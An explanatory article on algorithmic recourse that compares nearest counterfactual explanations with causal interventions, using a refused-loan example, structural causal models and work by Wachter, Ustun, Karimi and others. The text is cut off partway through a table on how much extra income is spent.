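# Algorithmic recourse: causal interventions compared with nearest counterfactual explanations

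## What algorithmic recourse is and where the idea came from

Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision by acting, for instance by saving more or paying off a debt. The term also covers the study of how to recommend such actions. Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. People who are turned down tend to ask why, and what they can do to get a different answer next time. Researchers disagree about how to answer the second question. Some identify the data closest to the person's own that the model would have accepted. Others, following Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera's *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), object that changing one thing changes others, and that advice has to allow for those effects.

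### A refused loan

A small example from Karimi and colleagues is enough to compare the two approaches. A lender adds each applicant's annual salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total is at least $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a total of $200,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

Salary and balance are *features*, the items of data about a person that the model uses. The rule is a *classifier*, which takes a person's features and returns a label, here "approve" or "refuse". Like most classifiers, it computes a score and then compares it with a *decision threshold*, here $225,000. A working credit model usually has more features, and a computer fits its weights to records of past borrowers, whereas somebody picked the weight of five in this example.

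The applicant can close the $25,000 gap by adding $5,000 to the balance, which the rule counts five times over, or by earning $25,000 more. But if the applicant saves part of every pay packet, a raise of only $10,000 is enough, because the extra income also increases the balance.

### From altered inputs to recourse

The idea of explaining a decision by altering its inputs began outside lending. In 2014, Martens and Provost's *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* addressed a problem in online advertising. Firms do not want their advertisements next to pornography or hate speech, so they use a classifier to flag objectionable web pages. The classifier's vocabulary may run to millions of words, and a list of that many weights is too long to be a useful explanation. Martens and Provost defined an explanation as a minimal set of words, such that removing all of them from the page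 changes its label but removing only some does not. For one page flagged as adult content, the set included "welcome", which makes sense because adult sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age.

They classified web pages, which cannot act to change their labels, and wrote for managers, staff who deal with customers, and developers looking for faults. They expressly excluded systems such as credit scoring, where regulators often require a lender to be able to justify every decision the model might make.

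Tolomei, Haines and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking*, came closer to giving advice. They separated static features, such as age, from adjustable ones, such as the amount of carbohydrate a patient eats each day. Their algorithm works on a forest of decision trees, a classifier in which many small flow charts vote. For each tree that voted "no", it finds the paths that end in "yes" and shifts the features just far enough to follow one of them. It keeps the shifts that change the vote of the whole forest and picks the one with the lowest cost, which represents effort. Their opening example is a patient at risk of a heart attack, though they tested the method on low-quality advertisements in a Yahoo network. The issue in the later dispute is already present in the medical example, where the features include both diet and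 blood pressure. A change of diet may well change blood pressure too, but the algorithm treats each feature as something to set on its own.

Later the same year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) shifted the focus to the person affected by the decision. Their paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, entered a dispute about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Much of that dispute assumed that an explanation must reveal a model's internal logic, which is hard to do and which companies resist. Wachter and colleagues started instead from what an explanation is for. It can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what would have to change to get a different decision in future. They argued that none of these purposes requires revealing the model's internal logic. It is enough to tell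 a refused applicant that the income on file was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have secured the loan.

Wachter and colleagues called such a statement a *counterfactual explanation* and gave it this form: a score resulted because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant", a different score would have resulted. Ideally, the other values are as close as possible to the real ones. Critics later objected to the clause about constancy. Wachter and colleagues knew what it left out and acknowledged that they used no causal model, but they suggested calculating changes in income and career together so that the imagined applicant could exist.

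Altering a future decision was one of three aims of counterfactual explanations. *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022) traces algorithmic recourse to these methods, but argues that recourse has since become a problem of recommending rather than explaining. The separation began with *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), in which Ustun, Spangher and Liu wrote that machine learning had no formal study of recourse and set out to start one. They defined recourse as "the ability of a person to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed ...".

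By that definition, a model may fail to provide recourse even if its workings are clear. A lender could publish a rule that anyone can check by hand and still leave some applicants unable to reach the threshold, because the rule depends on age or something else they can't change. The same classifier may provide recourse at one threshold but not at a stricter one. The required change may also be possible only in theory. Ustun and colleagues give the example of a person who would have to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features like the lender's rule does, they built a search that finds the easiest feasible change or proves that none exists. They called a list of such changes a *flipset*.

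### Why recourse matters

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that being able to reverse a loan refusal has value beyond the loan itself, because it helps people plan. People reach distant goals through a series of steps. For example, someone might borrow to buy a car, which they need to get to a better-paid job, which they want in order to support a family. If the loan is refused, every later step is in doubt. To plan a way round the refusal, the person has to know what would lead to a better decision, because a goal is only a hope until there is some means of reaching it. Planning over years therefore depends on trust that there will be a way to put things right when they go wrong.

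Venkatasubramanian and Alfano treat recourse as what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls a *modally robust* good, one that delivers a benefit across a range of circumstances that might have arisen as well as in those that did. Friendship is an example, because a friend who favours you now would still favour you if your luck turned. Similarly, people with recourse have a standing power to get refusals overturned, and know they have it, which is more than the single benefit of getting one refusal overturned. For readers who ground ethics in duties rather than consequences, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer a parallel argument from dignity. On Kant's account, dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's own ends and direct one's own life, and both require the kind of planning that recourse protects.

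The argument is strongest for people with little margin, because a single adverse decision can set off a string of losses. They cite a Federal Reserve report in which 46% of American adults could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. In a New Jersey study, 42% of people whose driving licences were suspended said they lost their jobs, and 45% of those could not find new work.

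Venkatasubramanian and Alfano raise an objection to their own case for recourse. It may distract from the real problem, which is that so many lives are precarious, and it may give struggling people a list of tasks and blame them for not completing it. They answer that academics can work on both recourse and precarity, and that recourse already exists but is unevenly distributed. For example, wealthy people pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket expunged. This seems to answer the worry about distraction, but it does less to address the burden, since distributing recourse evenly would still leave the work to the person refused. They propose letting relatives or appointed representatives act for people who cannot act for themselves, which would relieve some people of the burden.

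They also distinguish recourse in a narrow sense from *appeal*. If the applicant really has $30,000 in the bank and the lender's file is out of date, the remedy is an appeal to correct the file, and the applicant doesn't need to save or earn anything. If the file is accurate, the applicant has to change something in the world. Wachter and colleagues had used one kind of statement for both purposes, but the question of how changing one item affects the rest of a person's data arises only when the file is accurate.

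Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera asked that question in a February 2020 preprint, published in 2021. They wrote that a counterfactual explanation tells people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They proposed searching over actions and working out what each action would do to all the features. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues first posted *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* in October 2020. The published version (2022) listed more than fifty technical papers and found that most of them produced explanations rather than recommendations for action.

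### An ability, a list of changes or a process

These authors define recourse differently. Ustun and colleagues define it as an ability. Shalmali Joshi and colleagues, in a 2019 paper quoted in the survey, define it as a set of changes that a person can undertake to improve an outcome. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call it a systematic process of reversing unfavourable decisions across a range of scenarios. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera also call it a process, by which individuals change their situation to get the result they want. The survey's own definition is meant to combine these, and holds that a person has recourse if they can understand an unfavourable decision and act accordingly to change it.

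These definitions give different results in some cases. Suppose the loan applicant could easily save another $5,000, but the lender sends only a letter of refusal. By the definition that Ustun and colleagues use, the applicant has recourse because there is a way to get over the threshold, and an auditor could confirm this without speaking to the applicant. By the survey's definition, the applicant has no recourse until somebody explains what to do. Now suppose the lender does send the advice, but the threshold rises during the year the applicant spends saving. The applicant had a list of changes and the ability to get approved, but only under a model that no longer exists. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would say that the process failed, because its purpose was to let people plan.

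It is probably best to start by defining recourse as an ability. A list of changes is useful only if it enables someone to get the decision changed, and much the same is true of a process. But the definition by Ustun and colleagues relies heavily on the assumption of a "fixed model", and lenders do revise their models.

### Causes in the loan example

The lender's rule ignores a connection between the applicant's salary and balance. Suppose, as Karimi and colleagues do, that people in the applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, arrows run from salary to balance and from both to the lender's decision. The *descendants* of a variable are the variables it affects, directly or through others. Balance is a descendant of salary, and the decision is a descendant of both, but salary is not a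 descendant of balance or the decision.

The graph leaves out how large the effects are. For that, each variable needs an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and from a *background variable*, which stands for everything unrecorded that also affects it and which statisticians often call noise. A causal graph together with such equations makes a *structural causal model*; Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), set out the general form. The structural equation for the applicant's savings is:

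balance := 0.3 × salary + background variable

The sign := shows the direction of causation, here from salary to balance. Ordinary algebra would let one rearrange the equation to calculate salary from balance, which might work tolerably well for guessing a stranger's salary. But the rearranged equation would be wrong about the effects of an action, because a gift of money raises a person's balance without raising their salary.

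For this applicant, 30% of $75,000 is $22,500, and the balance is $25,000, so the background variable is $2,500. That figure might reflect a gift, low rent or a frugal year. Someone else with the same salary and $18,000 in the bank has a background variable of minus $4,500. The equation is crude, since real savings build up over time and do not jump when salary does, but it is enough to illustrate the method.

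An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, which replaces that variable's equation in the model and leaves every other equation unchanged. If the applicant sets the balance to $30,000, this removes the savings equation and the arrow from salary to balance. Salary stays at $75,000 because balance does not affect it. If the applicant instead takes a job at $85,000, the savings equation still applies. The balance becomes $28,000, which is 30 per cent of the new salary ($25,500) plus the background variable's $2,500. The lender's total is then $85,000 plus $140,000, or $225,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the total, $1 directly and $1.50 through the balance, so a rise of $10,000 closes a gap of $25,000.

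### Two senses of "counterfactual"

Both camps call their results counterfactuals, which obscures a disagreement between them. In philosophy, a counterfactual is a statement about what would be the case if something were otherwise. In the best-known analysis, from Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973, "if p were the case, q would be the case" is true when q holds in the closest possible world where p holds. A world is close when it differs only slightly from the actual one. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of the closest possible world, but they start with the outcome, a granted loan, and look for the smallest change to the applicant's features that would produce it. If change is measured in dollars, the result in this example is an applicant with the same salary and $5,000 more in the bank.

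The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave counterfactuals another basis, in structural causal models. The calculation has three steps, and the pay rise above went through all of them:

1. *Abduction*: infer the background variables from what is known about this person ($2,500 for the balance).
2. *Action*: carry out the intervention on the equations (salary becomes $85,000).
3. *Prediction*: run the altered equations forward with the same background variables (the balance becomes $28,000).

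The result is a *structural counterfactual*, the features that this particular person would have after the intervention. Abduction makes it specific to that person. An applicant with a background variable of minus $4,500 would get the same rise but end up with $21,000 in the bank.

| Applicant | Salary | Balance | Salary + 5 × balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 | refuse |
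| $5,000 more in the bank | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 | approve |
| $10,000 rise, balance held constant | $85,000 | $25,000 | $210,000 | refuse |
| $10,000 rise, balance follows salary | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 | approve |

The two rows with a pay rise assume the same rise but end in opposite decisions. The rise falls $15,000 short if all other variables stay constant, as in the definition by Wachter and colleagues, but it is enough if the savings equation applies.

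Writers on recourse often trace the closest-world sense of "counterfactual" to Lewis, but the attribution fits only loosely. Lewis compared whole worlds, including their laws, and a world in which the applicant gets a raise and abruptly stops saving is not obviously closer to ours than one in which the applicant keeps saving. The method leaves the savings balance unchanged because it measures closeness between two rows of data. Wachter and colleagues thought that their procedure, in execution, perhaps looked more like Pearl's "mini-surgeries" on equations than the small "miracles" by which Lewis's nearby worlds depart from ours, although it used no causal knowledge.

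Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera wanted to call such explanations *contrastive* rather than counterfactual, since they contrast the applicant's data with data that the model would accept. The survey keeps that label but accepts that both kinds of answer are counterfactual, each about a different point in the history of the refusal. One is about what profile would have led to the loan, and the other is about what actions would have led to such a profile. An applicant who takes the better-paid job reaches an acceptable profile, $85,000 and $28,000, though it is further from the starting point than the nearest acceptable one. A lender can answer the question about profiles with its classifier alone, but to answer the question about actions it also needs the savings equation, which the classifier does not contain.

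## The case for nearest counterfactual explanations

A *nearest counterfactual explanation* is the set of feature values closest to a person's own that the model would have accepted. To find one is to solve an optimisation problem, which Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera write in a form that covers most of the methods before theirs:

minimise dist(x, x_F), subject to h(x) ≠ h(x_F) and x ∈ P

Here x_F stands for the person's actual features, x for an alternative set of values, and h for the model, which stays fixed. The function dist measures the distance between x_F and x. P is an optional set of plausible profiles, which excludes combinations of features that no real person could have.

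### What counts as near

The refused loan applicant is $25,000 short of the threshold. Raising their salary by a dollars and their bank balance by b dollars closes the gap when a + 5b = 25,000. Infinitely many combinations satisfy this equation, and the choice of distance determines which one counts as nearest.

| Distance to minimise | Extra salary | Extra balance |
|---|---|---|
| Total dollars changed | $0 | $5,000 |
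| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | $962 | $4,808 |
| Largest single change | $4,167 | $4,167 |
| Number of features changed | $25,000, or none | none, or $5,000 |
| Total change, each divided by its typical spread | $25,000 | $0 |

The last row uses invented spreads of $30,000 for salaries and $4,000 for balances. In such a population, a $25,000 difference in salary is ordinary but a $5,000 difference in balance is large, so the nearest counterfactual switches from saving more to earning more. Measuring distance by the number of changed features gives a tie.

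Wachter and colleagues recommend the kind of distance in the last row as a first choice, to be refined for each task. They measure spread by the *median absolute deviation*, the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Adding up the scaled changes tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

They illustrated the effect with a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each student, they looked for the nearest profile with an average prediction. Under plain Euclidean distance, with race restricted to the two values in the data, one student's earlier grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's had to fall from 3.7 to minus 1.6. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so Euclidean distance treats even an absurd change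 in grades as small. With the recommended distance, earlier grades stayed the same and the first student's exam score had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9.

### How to search, and what each search guarantees

Wachter and colleagues search by gradient descent, the technique that trains neural networks. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the algorithm adjusts the applicant's features to minimise

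λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's score for the new profile, y′ is the target score and d is the distance. The algorithm starts from random feature values and changes them step by step in whichever direction reduces the total. It then raises λ, which puts more weight on reaching the target, and repeats until the score is close enough. Since this can end in a dip that is not the lowest one, Wachter and colleagues run it from several starting points and keep the best result. The search is practical even for very large networks. But it needs a model whose score varies smoothly with its inputs, and it can't rule out a nearer profile that it missed.

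Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, use tools from software verification to guarantee that no acceptable profile is much nearer than the one they find. Their method, MACE, translates the model, the distance and any constraints into one logical formula. A satisfiability solver then either finds an acceptable profile within a given distance of the applicant or proves that there is none. MACE repeatedly halves the range of possible distances to the nearest profile. If distances are scaled to run from 0 to 1, ten rounds determine that distance to within a thousandth. MACE returns a profile and a proven lower limit on the distance to any acceptable profile.

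They tested MACE on two datasets about lending and one about bail, with 500 unfavourably classified people for each model. It found a plausible answer for everyone. On average, its answers were 70%, 75% and 21% closer on the three datasets than those of the competing methods, which included the search by Ustun and colleagues. That search produced plausible answers for at most 18% of people on one of the lending datasets, because the version tested did not require a category such as occupation to take exactly one value. Users of the method can add that requirement, so the result is weaker evidence against it than it looks.

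MACE takes longer to run because of its guarantee. *NICE* (2021), which presents a rival method, leaves MACE out of its comparison partly because the solver makes MACE slow. The MACE experiments used neural networks with only two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and Karimi, Barthe and colleagues left larger models to future work.

*FACE* (2019), by Rafael Poyiadzi and colleagues, puts less weight on finding the nearest counterfactual than on finding one that people can reach. The method links similar people in a dataset into a network and looks for a route from the applicant to someone whom the model accepts with enough confidence. It favors routes that are short and pass through regions where data are dense, and it finds the best one with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest path in a network. Applicants can also rule out steps that they refuse to take, such as getting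 divorced. The route is the best in that network, but a nearer profile may exist that nobody in the data has. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) also reports that a standard implementation needs memory proportional to the square of the number of people, so that paper's experiments used only a sample of the data.

### Plausible answers, and more than one

In their survey, Karimi and colleagues sort plausibility constraints into three kinds. A constraint can require a profile to stay within the permitted values of each feature, to lie in a well-populated region of the data, or to match a real or typical person. Wachter and colleagues found that they needed the first kind when their unconstrained search gave students a race of 0.3 or minus 1. They concluded that finding a *possible* world is at least as important as finding a close one.

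Such constraints can lengthen the distance considerably. For one model in the MACE experiments, a fifth of the nearest profiles had a different age from the applicant's when distance was measured as the average change across features, and many of them were younger. When distance was measured as the largest change in any single feature, 84% had a different age. When Karimi, Barthe and colleagues prohibited changes of age, the average distance doubled under the first measure and rose by a third under the second. For applicants whose nearest profile had a different age, the original advice had looked easy because it relied on a change they could not make.

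Diversity constraints address a different problem: the lender doesn't know which changes the applicant would find easiest. Wachter and colleagues suggested offering several counterfactuals, and the random starting points in their method already produce some. MACE instead adds a clause to the formula that excludes the answers already found, then runs again. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues give the example of John, a borrower whose latest bill was $370 and latest payment $40. A model predicts that he will default. One answer leaves his bill almost unchanged and raises the payment to $1,448. Another cuts the bill to zero and raises the payment to $1,241. The last cuts the bill to zero, raises the payment to only $390, and changes his education from "some university" to a graduate degree. They interpret the education change as handing in documents to confirm a degree, which helps John only if he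 already has one.

### Checking whether any recourse exists

Ustun and colleagues search over actions, which are lists of changes to features. Each person's *action set* contains the actions open to them. For an immutable feature, the only permitted change is zero. The set also allows someone to gain a doctorate but not lose one, and it keeps the number of credit cards a whole number.

"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" measures cost in population percentiles, since dollars and months are not comparable. For auditing a model, an action's cost is its largest percentile shift in any one feature. If the lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, every action that changes the decision moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. For advice to individuals, the paper proposes another measure, based on the share of people who still rank above them. A move from the 90th to the 95th percentile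 halves that share, and its cost is between six and seven times that of a move from the 50th to the 55th. Both measures treat a percentile as equally hard to gain in every feature unless an expert sets different weights.

The search is an *integer programme*, an optimisation problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Each actionable feature has a grid of possible changes, such as $0, $1,000 or $2,000 more in the bank, and each change has an on-off switch. The solver must turn on exactly one switch per feature so that the weighted changes make up the shortfall in the score at the lowest cost. In the experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the lowest-cost action on the grid or prove that none would suffice.

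The proof is simple in principle because the classifier is linear. If every actionable feature moves as far as it can in the helpful direction and the score is still too low, no combination of changes will be enough. Suppose the loan applicant has no prospect of a raise and can save at most another $3,000. The best attainable total is $215,000, so the applicant has no recourse, which a failed search alone would not prove.

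Ustun and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and doesn't put everyone in the same class. Including even one immutable feature can break this guarantee. But leaving such features out may reduce accuracy, and they construct a case where the most accurate classifier possible denies some people recourse.

Their three experiments used public credit data. In one, they trained models on records of 30,000 credit card holders and varied a setting that makes a model rely on fewer features. This hardly affected the error rate. Everyone had recourse under the looser settings, but some people had none under the stricter ones, and the median cost of recourse for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggested that a developer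 could replace it with one for recent defaults.

Another experiment used data on 150,000 borrowers to compare two models. The first was trained on a representative sample, and the second on the same sample without anyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young people in credit records. Both were set to approve 10% of applicants. Among young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. In the remaining experiment, on 1,000 German loan applicants, costs differed between men and women even though the model did not use gender.

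The experiments are good evidence that audits are useful, since a developer who looked only at error rates would have missed the first problem. They are weaker evidence about advice, because Ustun and colleagues decided which features counted as actionable and did not follow borrowers to see whether they could make the listed changes.

### Explaining without a causal model

These methods are appealing largely because they assume so little. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that a balance of $30,000 would have secured the loan. This is a claim about the lender's own rule, and anyone who can run the rule can check it immediately. The claim is true whether or not salary affects savings. Wachter and colleagues compare it to explaining why someone holds a belief. If a person trusts a stranger for being a Capricorn, the star sign correctly explains that trust, even though star signs have nothing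 to do with honesty.

The lender needs only its classifier to find a nearest counterfactual explanation. MACE and the integer programme require full access to the classifier, but the survey lists other methods that require only its outputs. An outside auditor could use those methods without seeing the lender's code.

Wachter and colleagues made what they called "naive assumptions that variables are independent of one another", partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. One of their examples was a model that predicts the risk of diabetes. They doubted that a company could work out how the number of pregnancies, age and body mass index depend on each other and convey this to the public. They allowed that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might eventually help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment, but their own aim was to find out how far one could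 get with minimal assumptions.

The other, better reason is that people use explanations to look for mistakes in their files, and a mistake in one item doesn't change the others. Critics of the method tend to overlook this. If a clerk types an applicant's salary as $75,000 instead of $100,000, the balance on file is still correct. The method rightly leaves the balance unchanged, whereas a causal model would raise it along with the salary and get the answer wrong. The explanation also tells people which items to check. This matters when a company holds thousands of items about them and, on Wachter and colleagues' reading of European law, need not reveal which ones affected the decision.

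Developers and auditors can also use nearest counterfactual explanations to examine a model. In the law school example, the nearest profile for each black student had a different race, which showed that the network depended on race. The frequent changes of age in the MACE experiments suggested a similar problem. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue against using these explanations as advice, but say they should not be abandoned altogether. They accept that the explanations hold promise for checking data and for testing a model's robustness and fairness.

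These checks can show that a model relies on race, but they can't rule it out. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual covers only some of the model's dependencies. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue more generally that no method that explains a model from outside, after the fact, can certify that the model reasons fairly.

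### From explanation to advice

The defence is much weaker once the lender adds "so change this and reapply", because that advice assumes that everything else will stay the same. Wachter and colleagues conceded that unexpected dependencies between features "may undermine the utility of counterfactuals as guides for future behaviour". In their diabetes example, they told one woman that her risk score would have been lower if her insulin level had been 154.3. This helps to explain the score, but she can't change her insulin level without changing other things in her body.

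In the loan example, the advice to save $5,000 is sound, provided the applicant's salary doesn't change in the meantime. The advice to earn $25,000 more also works, but the raise is far larger than necessary. If the applicant keeps saving 30% of salary, the balance rises to $32,500 and the lender's total to $262,500, well over the threshold. A raise of $10,000 would have been enough. In other cases, a side effect lowers the score and the advice fails, and Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove when this can happen.

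The proof that no recourse exists is valid only under the same assumption, that changing one feature doesn't change the others. Suppose the applicant could get a raise of at most $10,000, and an auditor marks the balance as something the applicant can't change directly. The integer programme finds a best possible total of $210,000 and certifies that there is no recourse. But the raise would also increase the balance, and the applicant would get the loan.

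Ustun and colleagues warned that someone who follows a flipset may unknowingly alter a feature that it doesn't mention. They suggested listing the features that must not change or recommending a slightly larger change as a buffer. A buffer helps with small side effects, but the model's weights may still be a poor basis for advice. In their second experiment, the changes listed for a 28-year-old included one *more* payment between 60 and 89 days late. An auditor would want to know that another late payment improves the model's prediction, but no lender should recommend paying late.

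Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera conclude that methods presented as free of causal assumptions rely on strong ones when used to give advice. They assume either that the features are independent or that people can change some features and hold the rest fixed without effort. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) puts the point more mildly, treating independent features as the simplest non-trivial causal model of recourse. That seems fair, since the explanation itself involves no causal claim and the advice adds only a very simple one, which is sometimes true.

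Better plausibility constraints can close some of the gap between nearest counterfactual explanations and causal interventions. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) extends FACE with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of which features tend to occur together. The method penalizes each short stretch of a path according to its length and how improbable the features are there, so a path that separates features which usually occur together receives a high penalty.

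The loan example suggests that, with this kind of constraint, a search can find the result of an action without a causal model. In the population that Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera simulated for it, balances typically differ from 30% of salary by about $2,500, and the applicant's balance is exactly $2,500 above that level. The nearest acceptable profile in dollars has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $30,000. That balance is $7,500 above 30% of salary, three times the usual deviation and very rare. If the search is limited to balances no more unusual than the applicant's own, the nearest acceptable profile becomes a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. The applicant would reach this same profile by taking a $10,000 raise and saving as before.

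But the search lists it as two tasks, earning $10,000 more and saving $3,000 more, and doesn't show the applicant that the second will follow from the first. The data also don't show which way the influence runs. Salaries and balances rise together in the records, and that alone doesn't rule out that a gift of $3,000 would bring a raise.

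## The case for causal recourse

*Causal recourse* treats each action as an intervention whose effects spread to other features, so a raise and the resulting savings count as one task. Karimi and colleagues argue for this approach by challenging two assumptions behind turning a nearest counterfactual explanation into advice.

### From a difference to an action

A nearest counterfactual explanation gives the difference between an applicant's profile and the nearest acceptable one, which might be $5,000 more in the bank and no change in salary. Anyone who passes this difference on as advice treats it as a set of actions and assumes that the applicant will reach the acceptable profile by making those changes. That assumption holds only if the features are independent or the applicant can hold the other features fixed.

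The other assumption, that distance measures effort and the nearest profile is therefore the easiest to reach, can fail when one action causes most of the changes that a more distant profile requires. In the loan example, a $10,000 raise leads to a profile $13,000 away from the applicant's, while the nearest one in dollars is $5,000 away, but $3,000 of the $13,000 follows from saving as usual.

A near profile can also be hard to reach. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a better rice harvest and has a model that predicts yield from temperature, sunlight, water and other conditions. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a paddy at a higher elevation. But each 100 metres of elevation lowers the temperature by about 1°C, so the cold may cancel the benefit and leave the predicted yield unchanged. To match the recommended profile, the team would have to keep the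 temperature constant, perhaps by building a climate-controlled greenhouse. The distance between the two profiles does not include the cost of the greenhouse, because the temperature is the same in both.

### Searching for the cheapest intervention

Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest profile with this problem:

minimise cost(A; x_F), subject to h(x_SCF) ≠ h(x_F), x_SCF = S_A(S⁻¹(x_F)), x_SCF ∈ P and A ∈ F

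A is a set of interventions, F contains the actions open to the person, S is the set of structural equations, and x_SCF is the structural counterfactual, the profile the person would have after acting. As before, x_F is the person's actual profile, h is the lender's model and P is the optional set of plausible profiles. The search now minimises the cost of the actions, and the final profile results from those actions.

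The expression S_A(S⁻¹(x_F)) represents Pearl's three steps. S⁻¹ runs the equations backwards to recover the background variables (abduction), the subscript A marks the altered equations (action), and running those equations forward gives the prediction.

If each equation simply adds its background variable at the end, the three steps reduce to a rule for each feature:

- If the person sets the feature, its new value is the old value plus the chosen change.
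- Otherwise, its new value is the old value plus f(new causes) − f(old causes), where f is the part of the equation that depends on the feature's direct causes.

The background variable cancels out of the rule because it is the same before and after the action. For the loan applicant's $10,000 raise, the rule gives a new balance of $25,000 + 0.3 × $85,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $28,000, the same as the three steps. The raise is 13.3% of the old salary, which the paper rounds up to 14%. In a longer chain of causes, one applies the rule to each feature in turn, causes before effects, so that each calculation uses the new values of the feature's causes.

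The calculation requires that a person's features uniquely determine their background variables, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two features at once. It also requires the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues soon acknowledged is generally unknown. Given such a model, existing search methods can use the rule as one more constraint. Karimi and colleagues did this by adapting the code of MACE, the solver-based method. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still uses the same three steps to work out the effects of a recommendation.

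Causal recourse does not always recommend a different action from a nearest counterfactual explanation. In their examples, Karimi and colleagues measure the size of an action by dividing each change by the feature's range in the population and adding the results. When savings rise with salary, an extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to the lender's total, and an extra dollar in the bank adds $5. The raise is therefore the smaller action when salaries range more than twice as widely as balances. A nearest counterfactual explanation ignores the effect of salary on savings, so each dollar of salary adds only $1, and the raise is the smaller action only when salaries range more than five times as widely.

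When salaries range between two and five times as widely as balances, the causal method recommends a $10,000 raise, while the nearest counterfactual method recommends saving $5,000. The simulated population in the paper falls within these limits. Karimi and colleagues found that saving $5,000 took about twice as much effort as the raise, which by their formula means that salaries ranged about four times as widely as balances. If the ratio is below two, both methods recommend saving $5,000. If it is above five, both recommend a raise, but the causal method recommends $10,000 and the nearest counterfactual method recommends $25,000.

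### When advice from a counterfactual is certain to work

The paper's Proposition 3.1 states when a person can safely treat a nearest counterfactual explanation as a list of actions. Suppose the person changes only the features that differ between their current profile and the nearest counterfactual profile, by exactly the stated amounts. They are certain to end up with the counterfactual profile if and only if the changed features have no causal descendants among the remaining features.

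The proof uses the rule above, that a feature the person leaves alone changes only by f(new causes) − f(old causes). If the changed features have no descendants, the causes of every other feature stay the same, so this difference is zero and no other feature changes. If they do have descendants, the difference is generally not zero, and the person ends up with a different profile. The proof excludes rare exceptions, such as an equation that is flat over some range, where a small change in the cause has no effect.

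A nearest counterfactual usually lies at the edge of what the model accepts, since a profile further past the edge would be further from the person's current one. Someone who follows the advice and ends up with a different profile may still be accepted, but even a small side effect that lowers the score can lead to a refusal. If a side effect raises the score, a smaller change would have been enough, as with the advice to earn $25,000 more. The advice to save $5,000 meets the condition in Proposition 3.1 because salary does not depend on the balance, so the criticism doesn't apply to it.

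A lender could meet the condition by recommending changes only to features without descendants. Karimi and colleagues object that this limits people's choices, since the lender could never suggest a better-paid job. The lender could instead tell people to hold the descendants constant, but the applicant with a $25,000 raise would then have to get rid of $7,500 in new savings to keep the balance at $25,000. This would serve no purpose, since the lender would approve the loan with or without those savings.

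In other cases, holding a feature constant is useful but takes effort, as it would in the rice paddy. Karimi and colleagues criticise the usual cost measures for leaving out this effort, but the formula in their own examples also leaves it out, since it adds up only the sizes of the changes.

The condition always holds if no feature affects another. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) calls this the assumption of *independently manipulable features* and notes that it makes causal and non-causal recourse equivalent.

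### Advice that falls short

In the loan example, ignoring causes makes the advice too demanding. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. A lender grants a cash loan if income minus expenditure is at least 1, in standardised units. One person has an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5, so the difference is 0.5 and the lender refuses. Income is the only thing this person can change.

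If expenditure stays constant, a rise of 0.5 is enough. But suppose that people spend a share α of any extra income. After a rise of δ, the difference between income and expenditure is

(1 + δ) − (0.5 + αδ) = 0.5 + (1 − α)δ

This reaches 1 when δ = 1/(2(1 − α)). The equation in the paper has a sign error that makes expenditure fall as income rises, but the solution below it is correct.

| Share of extra income spent (α) | Rise needed | Difference after a rise of 0.5 |
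|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 (approve) |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.85 (refuse) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 (refuse) |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.60 (refuse) |
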